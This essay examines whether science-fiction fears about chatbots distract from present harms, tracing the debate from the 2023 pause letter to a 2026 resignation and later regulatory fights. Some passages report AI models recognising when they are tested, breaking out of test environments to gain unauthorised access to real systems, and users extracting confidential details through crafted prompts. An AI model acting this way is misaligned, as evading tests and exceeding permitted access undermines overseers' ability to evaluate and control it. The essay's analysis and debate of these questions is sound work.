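# Science-fiction fears about chatbots since ChatGPT, and whether they crowd out concrete ethical questions

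## From ChatGPT's release to the warnings of extinction

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is a program that converses with its user, and since late 2022 the best-known chatbots have run on language models. The American company OpenAI brought such programs to the general public when it released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months people disagreed about what to fear from them. Some scientists, company heads and campaigners warned that stronger successors might escape human control and kill everyone. Others answered that this was science fiction, and that it drew attention away from the harm chatbots were already causing their users.

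Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future; in arguments about AI it mostly means extinction. Present harms are those that AI systems in use already cause, such as false answers, bias, loss of privacy or exploited labour. Some of them affect people who have never used a chatbot. Harms to users are the present harms that chatbots cause the people using them: over-reliance, emotional dependence, manipulation and leaked data. The distraction argument is the claim that talk of existential risk displaces work on present harms.

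### November 2022 to May 2023

Writers in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, rated ChatGPT about as capable as earlier versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 model, yet more than a million people tried it within days of its release. The Decoder, an AI news site, attributed people's amazement to the interface, which let them simply talk to the model.

When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it described how the chatbot was trained. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. Trainers then ranked alternative replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. Over several rounds, the company adjusted the chatbot towards replies with high scores. That last stage has no built-in check against the facts ("there's currently no source of truth", in OpenAI's words). Before anyone signed a letter about extinction,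 the company had thus acknowledged two present harms, that ChatGPT "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" and that it sometimes shows bias.

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, using the name Sydney, sent messages declaring love to a newspaper columnist. On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4, which it described as less capable than humans in many real-world situations but as showing "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" (quoted in Willison, 2023).

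The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March. The institute is a campaigning organisation whose co-founders, as Fortune (2023) reported, include the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn of Skype. The press began covering the letter on 29 March, when it had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, the Montreal computer scientist who founded the research institute Mila, signed the same day, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). The Future of Life Institute later counted 31,810 signatories.

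The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, ruled out any ban on AI research as a whole or on products already on the market, such as ChatGPT.

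The letter centres on four questions. Should people let machines fill their information channels with propaganda and falsehood? Should they automate away every job, even the fulfilling ones? Should they build nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"? Should they risk losing control of civilisation? People already worried about propaganda and job losses from the language models of 2023, while the nonhuman minds and the loss of control were forecasts. The proposed remedies are similarly mixed: watermarks to distinguish synthetic text and pictures from real ones, liability for harm, audits, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. The first endnote cites, among other works, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and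 their two co-authors on that paper rejected the letter within days.

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May. His work on neural networks, the technique beneath all these systems, had earned him the nickname "Godfather of AI", and he now said that he regretted his life's work. In the interview that Fortune (2023) summarised that day, he first warned of human misuse, saying he found it hard to see how anyone could keep "bad actors" from using AI for bad things. Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023) lists his other worries, from convincing fake pictures in the near future to lost jobs and, further off, the end of humanity. Hinton added in a post that he had left so that he could speak without weighing the effect on Google, which had "acted very responsibly". The Associated Press' *'Godfather of AI' leaves Google, warns of tech's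 dangers* (2023) described sounding the alarm about AI as "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named Musk, Henry Kissinger and the linguist Noam Chomsky among those who had already done so.

On 30 May 2023, six months to the day after ChatGPT's release, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the preamble, people found it hard to raise the most severe risks in public, and a short statement might open the discussion.

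More than 350 people signed the extinction statement, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The climate writer Bill McKibben and Marian Rogers Croak, a vice-president at Google's centre for responsible AI, also signed. No leader from Meta did, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). In that release the center also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious use. The one-sentence statement leaves these harms out and names extinction as the only risk from AI, whereas the pause letter had raised propaganda and unemployment before the end of civilisation.

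### A resignation in September 2026

Insiders kept issuing warnings after 2023, but they reached much smaller audiences until September 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the reach of their posts on the social network X. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that it had put products ahead of safety, and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, in February 2026, and his post drew roughly 1 million views in two days. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, and his post passed 100 million views within days.

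Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from raw text. "The people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all", he wrote, giving the end of the decade as the date. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed his words with replies from two colleagues who were staying. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, put the chance above 10% within ten years. He also wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for doing this with a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks observed that senior employees generally worry more than junior ones. In VandeHei and Allen's reading, all three feared systems that will soon be able to improve themselves and will then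 be much harder to predict or control, rather than an imminent threat.

Many people who warn of AI risk avoid comparing it to *The Terminator*, the 1984 film in which a military computer network turns on humanity, because the comparison invites ridicule. But Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said AI development "doesn't look that different from, say, 'Terminator,' or from science fiction films", as quoted in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). His reason was that models now recognise when researchers are testing them, which he called "just a daily fact of working with these AIs" in an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

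Critics complained that AI companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and to attract rules that would shut out competitors. This complaint is weak against Coxon himself, who left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. A second complaint, that his post was vague, is harder to answer. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, objected that Coxon pointed to no project that someone could shut down, proposed no law and produced no document showing that a company had ignored a warning. VandeHei and Allen, who took him seriously, also called such warnings impossible to validate.

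So the resignation is good evidence of what people inside the laboratories believe, but much weaker evidence that they are right. Its enormous audience doesn't make them more likely to be right. Lichtenberg cites the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a belief that gains plausibility because people keep hearing it. This happens as easily with false beliefs as with true ones. Timing explains much of the resignation's reach. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Americans had also turned against the data centres that AI needs. In May 2023, Hinton had no such incident or public grievance to point to.

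### "Science fiction" as a label

Coxon used *The Terminator* to describe a scenario. Goudarzi used the language of science fiction in much the same way on the day of the extinction statement, when she contrasted "science fictionish possibilities", such as systems with human-like abilities and malign ends, with the "obvious effects" of language models. Used this way, the label describes how distant or strange a scenario is, but a scenario can resemble a film and still happen.

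Other writers link the fear to fiction. Two weeks after GPT-4 appeared, Reynolds (2023) argued in *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* that films and novels have coloured public views of intelligent machines, and quoted Gebru on the "huge power" of pop culture over people's thinking. This may well be true, but it does not count against the fear. Plenty of people learned to picture nuclear war from films, even though nuclear missiles are a real danger.

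The label can also be used simply to dismiss a warning. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026) does this with the word "Doomlord", and recommends hearing Coxon's prophecy by a campfire, from someone with a flashlight under the chin. In The Film Collaborative's documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?* (2018), the screenwriter Jonathan Nolan complained that Hollywood had cried wolf so often that the public had stopped paying attention to the idea of machines taking over. If Nolan is right, the films have made warnings of extinction harder to believe, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people believe the warnings because of the films.

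All of these uses, and the distraction argument too, were in circulation before ChatGPT. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, three months before the release, Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars from computing, the social sciences, the humanities and other fields in the summer of 2020. They asked which stories about AI people commonly tell, how far those stories differ from reality, who tells them and which ones are missing. *The Terminator* was the interviewees' most frequent example from fiction, followed by HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*. One interviewee spoke of "sci-fi-inspired fear" but thought it might be partly legitimate. Another thought human-level AI "more of a question for science fiction" than a realistic prospect. A third made a careful version of the distraction argument, saying that thought experiments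 about superintelligence make vivid, simple stories, but that being easy to tell does not mean they describe the greatest risk.

This shows that the complaint is older than ChatGPT, but not that any distraction took place, since Chubb and colleagues studied what experts believed about public stories, not the stories themselves or their effects. The interviewees' views also fit poorly with the later argument in two ways. They counted surveillance and the abuse of personal data among the dominant stories about AI, so they thought at least one present harm was already getting attention. And what they most missed was often cheerful or mundane, such as AI in farms and postal sorting, or some account of what people might want from the technology, whereas critics after 2022 spoke far more of harms. Some of the interviewees' confident judgements have also aged badly. One, speaking of the narrow systems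 of 2020, called it "absolute nonsense" that AI systems could substitute for humans.

### The concrete questions

The distraction argument assumes that chatbots already have problems from which a distant danger can distract people. False answers are the clearest example, and OpenAI provided one when it launched ChatGPT. When asked about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT, an older, related model, gave a cheerful account of the visit, while ChatGPT replied that Columbus had died in 1506. OpenAI meant the comparison to show progress, but Altman still warned people against using ChatGPT for anything important, The Decoder reported. The examples below are invented and describe ordinary situations.

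| Question | Example | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | A student cites a book from a chatbot's reply, and the book does not exist. | The user |
| Over-reliance | A man with chest pain reads in a chatbot's reply that it is probably heartburn, and stays at home. | The user |
| Emotional dependence | A teenager talks to a companion chatbot every night and stops seeing friends. | The user |
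| Privacy | A woman asks for advice about her divorce, and a technical fault exposes the conversation to strangers. | The user |
| Manipulation | A companion app answers every goodbye with a plea to stay, and its customer stays another hour. | The user |
| Bias | An employer sorts applications with a chatbot, and good candidates with foreign names end up at the bottom. | Job applicants |
| Labour | A contractor on low pay reads descriptions of abuse all day and labels them for a safety filter. | Workers |
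| Copyright | A company trains its model on a novelist's books without permission or payment. | Authors |

The division between users and everyone else matters because the early complaints were mostly about harms to everyone else. In May 2023, Goudarzi listed the "obvious effects" as misinformation, bias, copyright, plagiarism and influence on politics. Bender, whose reply to the extinction statement Goudarzi quoted, accused the industry of data theft, wasteful energy use, bias and pollution of the information supply. Neither list includes users becoming attached to the machine.

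## What the critics say is crowded out, and how

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, answered the pause letter almost as soon as it appeared. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a post in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, they agreed with the signatories that misinformation, the effect on work, and safety were three of the main risks of AI. But they complained that the letter focused on a speculative version of each problem instead of one that was already hurting people.

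### Three pairs of harms

The letter asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that the hard part of disinformation had always been distributing it, not writing it. Open language models good enough to write it had been around for some time, and Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no prominent campaign that used one. They worried more about carelessness. Language models learn to produce plausible statements, whether or not these are true, and people tend to rely too much on automated systems, a tendency called automation bias. CNET, a technology news site, had drafted 77 financial advice articles with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. A popular Twitter thread told of a dog that survived because ChatGPT had given the right diagnosis, and Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that nobody would hear about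 the wrong ones. That is fair, but they named nobody hurt by a wrong diagnosis, so in March 2023 their evidence for this harm was limited to CNET's errors and a reasonable inference.

The letter asked whether people should automate away every job, and cited OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks". Kapoor and Narayanan objected that a model's score on an exam written for humans reveals little about its usefulness in a job. They expected power to move from workers to a few companies. Companies had built image generators from artists' work without paying or crediting them, and people who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than two dollars an hour. A halt to training new models would help neither group. A tax on AI companies to fund the arts might help the artists, but it would take a hard political fight. Kapoor and Narayanan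 thought that "feel-good interventions" like a pause drew people away from such fights.

The critics contrast the letter's fear of losing control over civilisation with the danger of insecure chatbots. Users had already got almost every chatbot on the market to reveal confidential details by wording their requests cleverly. If a company connected such a chatbot to its customers' email and files, an attacker might steal private data, shut systems down or release a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. This is the least clear of the critics' contrasts, because the hacked assistant and the worm were also forecasts in 2023. But unlike the harms in the letter, existing models were already capable enough to cause them.

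Kapoor and Narayanan claimed that "these sci-fi worries have sucked up the oxygen" and diverted resources from pressing risks, including security risks. They gave no figures for how much attention or how many resources were diverted. They proposed relying on product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines, medical tools and personal assistants. They thought it was hopeless to try to contain language models the way nuclear weapons are contained, because a compressed model of about GPT-3's class already ran on a 2020 laptop.

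### The complaint spreads

On 31 March 2023, Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied to the letter, whose first endnote cites their paper *Stochastic Parrots*. Their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023) named three continuing harms: exploited workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Gebru and colleagues wrote that the letter addressed none of them. This was not quite right, because the letter included a request for watermarks on synthetic media, which they praised in the same statement. They blamed the letter's priorities on longtermism, a school of thought that gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

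Gebru and colleagues also objected to the letter's anthropomorphism, meaning language such as "powerful digital minds" that describes a machine as if it had a human mind. According to them, such phrases lure people into trusting ChatGPT's answers uncritically and into blaming the machine for harm that its builders should answer for. If they are right, warnings of extinction directly worsen over-reliance, even when they don't draw attention away from other issues. Their statement includes no measurement of this effect.

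In May, after Hinton's warning, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute urged readers to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science". On the day of the extinction statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, accepted that recent advances had perhaps made a rogue AI more likely, but denied that the danger was urgent. They argued that a "rogue human" with AI's help could do whatever such a system might do, and much earlier. They were also suspicious of the company heads who had signed the statement, whose proposed rules, they said, "would further cement their power".

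In June the journal *Nature* took the critics' side in an editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In the passage that the AI Now Institute reprinted, *Nature*'s editors argued that talk of an all-powerful machine drives nations to compete for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. They also argued that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Amba Kak, the institute's director, told the journal that the industry's letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

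In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), a reply to the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connelly, a historian who directs Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once. They added that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it, and that *Nature*'s editors could not possibly have the expertise to rule this one out. Their reply weakens the editorial's conclusion that the warnings are "fearmongering narratives". It does not answer the two reasons, since people may be able to worry about two dangers and still hear about both from the same few executives.

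Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this charge in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, in the February 2024 issue of *Scientific American*. The harms they list extend well beyond chatbots and include wrongful arrests, surveillance, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. They accused corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They cited one result from the summer of 2023, when AI companies met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that Hanna and Bender called toothless.

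### From warning to neglect

Most of these writers assumed that a warning about one danger reduces work on another. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the neuroscientist Blake Richards, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two Montreal colleagues tried to explain how. They argued that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, researchers have limited time, and funders must choose priorities. Attention is also limited, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focused on the same thing. They also argued that regulators who have superintelligence in mind write rules that fit other problems badly. A limit on the open release of models, for instance, might help against a runaway system but hinder efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies.

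Richards and colleagues also argued that giving priority to existential risk may hamper work on known harms, while "the converse is not true". A rogue system would have to clear several hurdles before it could kill everyone. It would need to manipulate people, command weapons of mass destruction or live off a fully automated economy, so work on manipulation now also helps guard against extinction. But they conceded that some research on existential risk, such as work on detecting manipulation that a model learns without anyone intending it, would "likely yield immediate benefits". They also thought that most people who raise the alarm about existential risk are sincere and have not considered the side effects.

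The critics usually run five claims together. They call for different evidence, and some could be true while others are false.

| Claim | What it predicts | Critics who make it |
|---|---|---|
| Less public worry | People who hear warnings of extinction care less about bias, privacy or false answers than people who do not. | Richards and colleagues |
| Less news coverage | Reports on present harms become rarer than they would have been as reports on extinction multiply. | Gebru and colleagues |
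| Less research money and talent | Grants and researchers move from present harms to the control of advanced systems. | AI Snake Oil |
| Less law | Governments that take up extinction pass fewer or weaker rules on present harms than they otherwise would. | Scientific American |
| More profit and authority for AI companies | Warnings bring companies investment, convenient rules or a bigger say in policy. | Lazar and colleagues |

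The claims about worry, coverage, research and law are claims of displacement, meaning that one concern gets less than it otherwise would because another gets more. A falling share does not by itself prove displacement. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI in one year, all on present harms, and 300 in a later year, with 60 on extinction and the rest on present harms. The share on present harms has fallen from 100 to 80 per cent, but the number has risen from 100 to 240. To prove displacement, a critic would have to show that newspapers would have printed more than 240 articles on present harms if they had not printed the 60 on extinction.

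### Criti-hype and the companies' interest

The claim about profit and authority rests largely on the idea of criti-hype and does not depend on attention being limited. Kapoor and Narayanan used the term for criticism that repeats, and so spreads, a seller's exaggerated claims about a technology. Belshaw, in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, credits the word to Lee Vinsel and connects it with the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps selling investors a "mind-control ray". Anyone who warns the public that Meta's advertising is irresistible is repeating the company's sales pitch. Warnings about present harms can therefore also be criti-hype, for instance if they overstate how easily a chatbot can manipulate its users.

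The pause letter would be an example of this process. OpenAI published GPT-4's exam results, the letter cited the company's paper as a reason for alarm, and investors and customers then heard from people who wanted to stop the company that its product was extraordinarily powerful. This is hype only if the claims are exaggerated, which was easier to argue in 2023 than it is now. Hanna and Bender compared language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", the fortune-telling toy. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a research environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). In November, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*), Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards, although the attack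 needs impractical amounts of computing power. Calling such systems capable isn't exaggeration, though it may still help sales.

A common reply to the charge is that many of the people who warn have nothing to sell. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, counted more than 100 professors of AI among the signatories of the extinction statement, and Hinton had left Google before he signed. Gebru and colleagues had already called academics enjoying the boom "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". Motives matter less than the two sides suppose, because an executive with many shares in an AI company can still be telling the truth, and a professor's warning can raise the value of those shares even if the professor owns none.

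Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, makes the bluntest version of the argument about money. He wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that whenever people cry doom, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". AI companies have grown rich as the warnings multiplied. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, and by August its revenue was running at $65 billion a year, more than seven times the pace at the end of 2025. But Kahn reports that strong demand for its coding tools drove part of that growth, and customers who want software written have a reason to buy those tools without any warnings of doom. Marcus doesn't compare investment before and after a warning, or between companies that warn and companies that don't.

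The critics also disagree about how companies are supposed to profit from talk of doom. *Nature*'s editors expected it to weaken the case for regulation, while Lazar and colleagues expected it to produce regulation that suits the companies. The claim that the industry uses such talk strategically becomes impossible to refute if a critic counts both the absence of rules and their arrival as proof.

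### The quarrel over "regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has gained control of the officials or rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, uses the phrase for established companies that seek rules only they can afford. Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025) reported that in October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a capture strategy "based on fear-mongering". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Sacks also has interests of his own, since he made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* pointed out.

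The quarrel resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker criticised Anthropic on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on X that the company tries to propose rules that slow the leading firms and favour smaller ones, often by exempting companies below a certain revenue or training budget. Sacks then objected that a regulator would become "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, and that developers would wait for approval of their models while China raced ahead. Kahn agreed with Amodei on the principle. He wrote that big restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to meet than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

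On 12 September, four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed outside evaluators inside every leading company, then coordination among companies in democracies, then agreements with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sacks told reporters, "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He argued that the companies could slow down by themselves if they were worried, and that product liability should discipline them, without any system of approvals (Constantin,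 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That puts him surprisingly close to Kapoor and Narayanan, who in 2023 had asked for product safety and consumer protection.

Amodei (2026) turned to legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which lists five elements of a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the most advanced systems. VandeHei and Allen report that the law would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and would let the government block training or releases. None of the five headings mentions dependence, privacy or false answers, although a risk assessment could cover them.

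Sacks called the plan obvious regulatory capture, because its costs are fixed. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take about 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's revenue at the August rate, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. An exemption for small companies would remove that burden, so the dispute is about who qualifies. In October Sacks had complained about a bill written by Anthropic that applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the arithmetical steps a computer performs. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he thought some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that a fixed threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Legislators could answer this by raising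 the threshold as computing gets cheaper. A harder problem is that safety campaigners also fear small models that anyone can download and alter, and an exemption for start-ups may also exempt those models.

People to the left of Sacks also worry about capture, but less about costs than about who decides. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous, and adds that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

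The evidence that the companies have gained authority is mixed. On 29 September the laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, which gives them about as much authority as an industry could want, and Anthropic has a bill circulating in Congress. Yet eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, no new laws had passed. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) found that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders and described them as a growing political liability. The companies have gained a lot of influence over what politicians discuss, but they have not obtained the statute that Sacks says would enrich them.

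### What the signatories feared

Critics of the pause letter tended to treat its signatories as a single camp. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked signatories what they thought. They emailed 143 people, mostly early signatories with public addresses, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories.

Hardly any of these signatories had signed in the hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. The group signed anyway because they wanted AI development to slow down. They hoped the letter would give companies that wished to be careful an excuse,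 prompt regulators to act sooner, and get the public to pay attention.

These signatories mostly described present or near-term harms: misinformation, manipulation, lost jobs, the concentration of power, the environmental cost, and the treatment of the workers who label training data. They were also very concerned that people tend to form bonds with even simple chatbots. So people who signed the supposedly science-fictional letter were worried about at least one harm to users that is missing from Goudarzi's and Bender's lists of May 2023.

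About a quarter of those approached took part, and Struckman and Kupiec call the sample exceptionally small and biased. The conversations also came after critics had attacked the letter, when signatories had some reason to play down apocalyptic fears. Even so, the interviews make it hard to claim that every signatory was indifferent to present harms. They are weaker evidence of the letter's effect, because the public read the letter and not the interviews. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called the letter "the only way to attract the attention that we have attracted". Signatories like him hoped that alarm over one danger would draw attention to others, whereas the critics argue that it distracts from them.

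### The charge in autumn 2026

Marcus signed the pause letter but refused to sign the extinction statement two months later. If people believed in the risk, he asked in CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), "why are you working on this at all?" By September 2026 he was one of several writers who answered Coxon's resignation with some form of the distraction argument. He defended Coxon against smears and accepted his testimony about what people inside the laboratories believe. But he rejected the extinction scenario because he had never seen anyone explain convincingly how a hostile superintelligence would get from wanting power to killing every human. Mainly, he argues that a decade of "Doomer" talk has made the leading AI companies richer and stronger, a concentration of power he considers highly dangerous in itself.

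Ethan Mollick, of the Wharton business school, is the mildest of the critics. "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", he said in an interview with Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*. He objects only that if people panic solely about the end of the world, they will not discuss how to make AI assist workers instead of replacing them, or what it is doing to schools. He also wants more talk of the benefits, such as tutoring and better health care. Unlike Hanna and Bender, he thinks the technology is formidable, calling it "a superhuman researcher at this point", so his argument does not depend on AI remaining limited.

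The science writer Philip Ball is more interested in who gets believed. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he accepts that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and blames journalists who never asked how Hubinger had arrived at his 10 per cent. He also thinks that stories of machines that have "gone rogue" let companies avoid responsibility. He cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who attributed the Hugging Face break-in to the usual safeguards being off and to OpenAI's engineers accidentally leaving the model a route to the internet. Her explanation is a useful correction about responsibility, but the incident still isn't reassuring, because the engineers had not told the model to attack anyone. A month later, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball argued that the industry has been setting the terms of the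 debate for years, and that its opponents should challenge those terms before they argue about probabilities.

Branko Marcetic's argument in the socialist magazine Jacobin barely depends on the claim that extinction fears crowd out other concerns. In *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), he calls the extinction debate beside the point because flawed AI is already dangerous enough. His main example is from the spring of 2026, when an American military analyst used a chatbot to write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials checked the report and called the operation off. A user trusting a false answer is the most ordinary of the present harms, but in this case it could have led to fighting between two nuclear powers.

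## Is ethical attention a limited resource?

Richards and colleagues took for granted that a society has limited attention. Philosophers had argued over the same assumption about fifteen years earlier, in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. Enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to bring thought-reading implants, material abundance and perhaps immortality, and ethicists were already debating who would have a right to them. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused both enthusiasts and opponents of squandering "the scarce and valuable resource of ethical concern".

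### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann objects to sentences that begin with something that might be possible one day, treat it as a fact, and end with a consequence that demands attention now. One of his examples is ageing. If doctors could ever stop people ageing, societies would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts that. But some advocates shorten it to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success. They skip the question of whether the research can work, which should come first.

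Trend lines can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Patients had managed 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and about 40 a few years later. According to the minutes, they might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. Nobody at the workshop seems to have defended or questioned the assumption that it would.

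Nordmann found the same fault in an argument about AI. In 2006 Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, argued that nobody could safely rule out human-level AI by 2050, and that people should therefore consider the possibility of having it within 50 years. Nordmann replied that Bostrom was treating a lack of certainty as if it made both outcomes equally likely. The warning is logically fair, since being unable to rule something out doesn't establish how likely it is. But Nordmann also called the prospect "incredible", and that now looks like a poor guide to what deserved attention. Ethicists who ignored his advice in 2007 would have had fifteen years to work on the subject before ChatGPT was released.

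Nordmann's example of a reasonable warning was global warming. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. Coxon's warning only partly meets this standard. There are documented cases of models recognising tests and breaking out of test environments, but the step from there to everyone's death is still hypothetical.

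The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a scenario was speculative was beside the point. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She wanted ethicists to pursue whatever was most valuable, whether or not it was current or likely. She added that, by ordinary cost-benefit analysis, even a very improbable outcome is worth preparing for if it would be bad enough. Her reply works even if ethical concern is scarce, because a scarce resource should go where it does the most good, and that may be in the future. But following her advice requires estimating that good, and for a speculative technology the estimate is largely guesswork.

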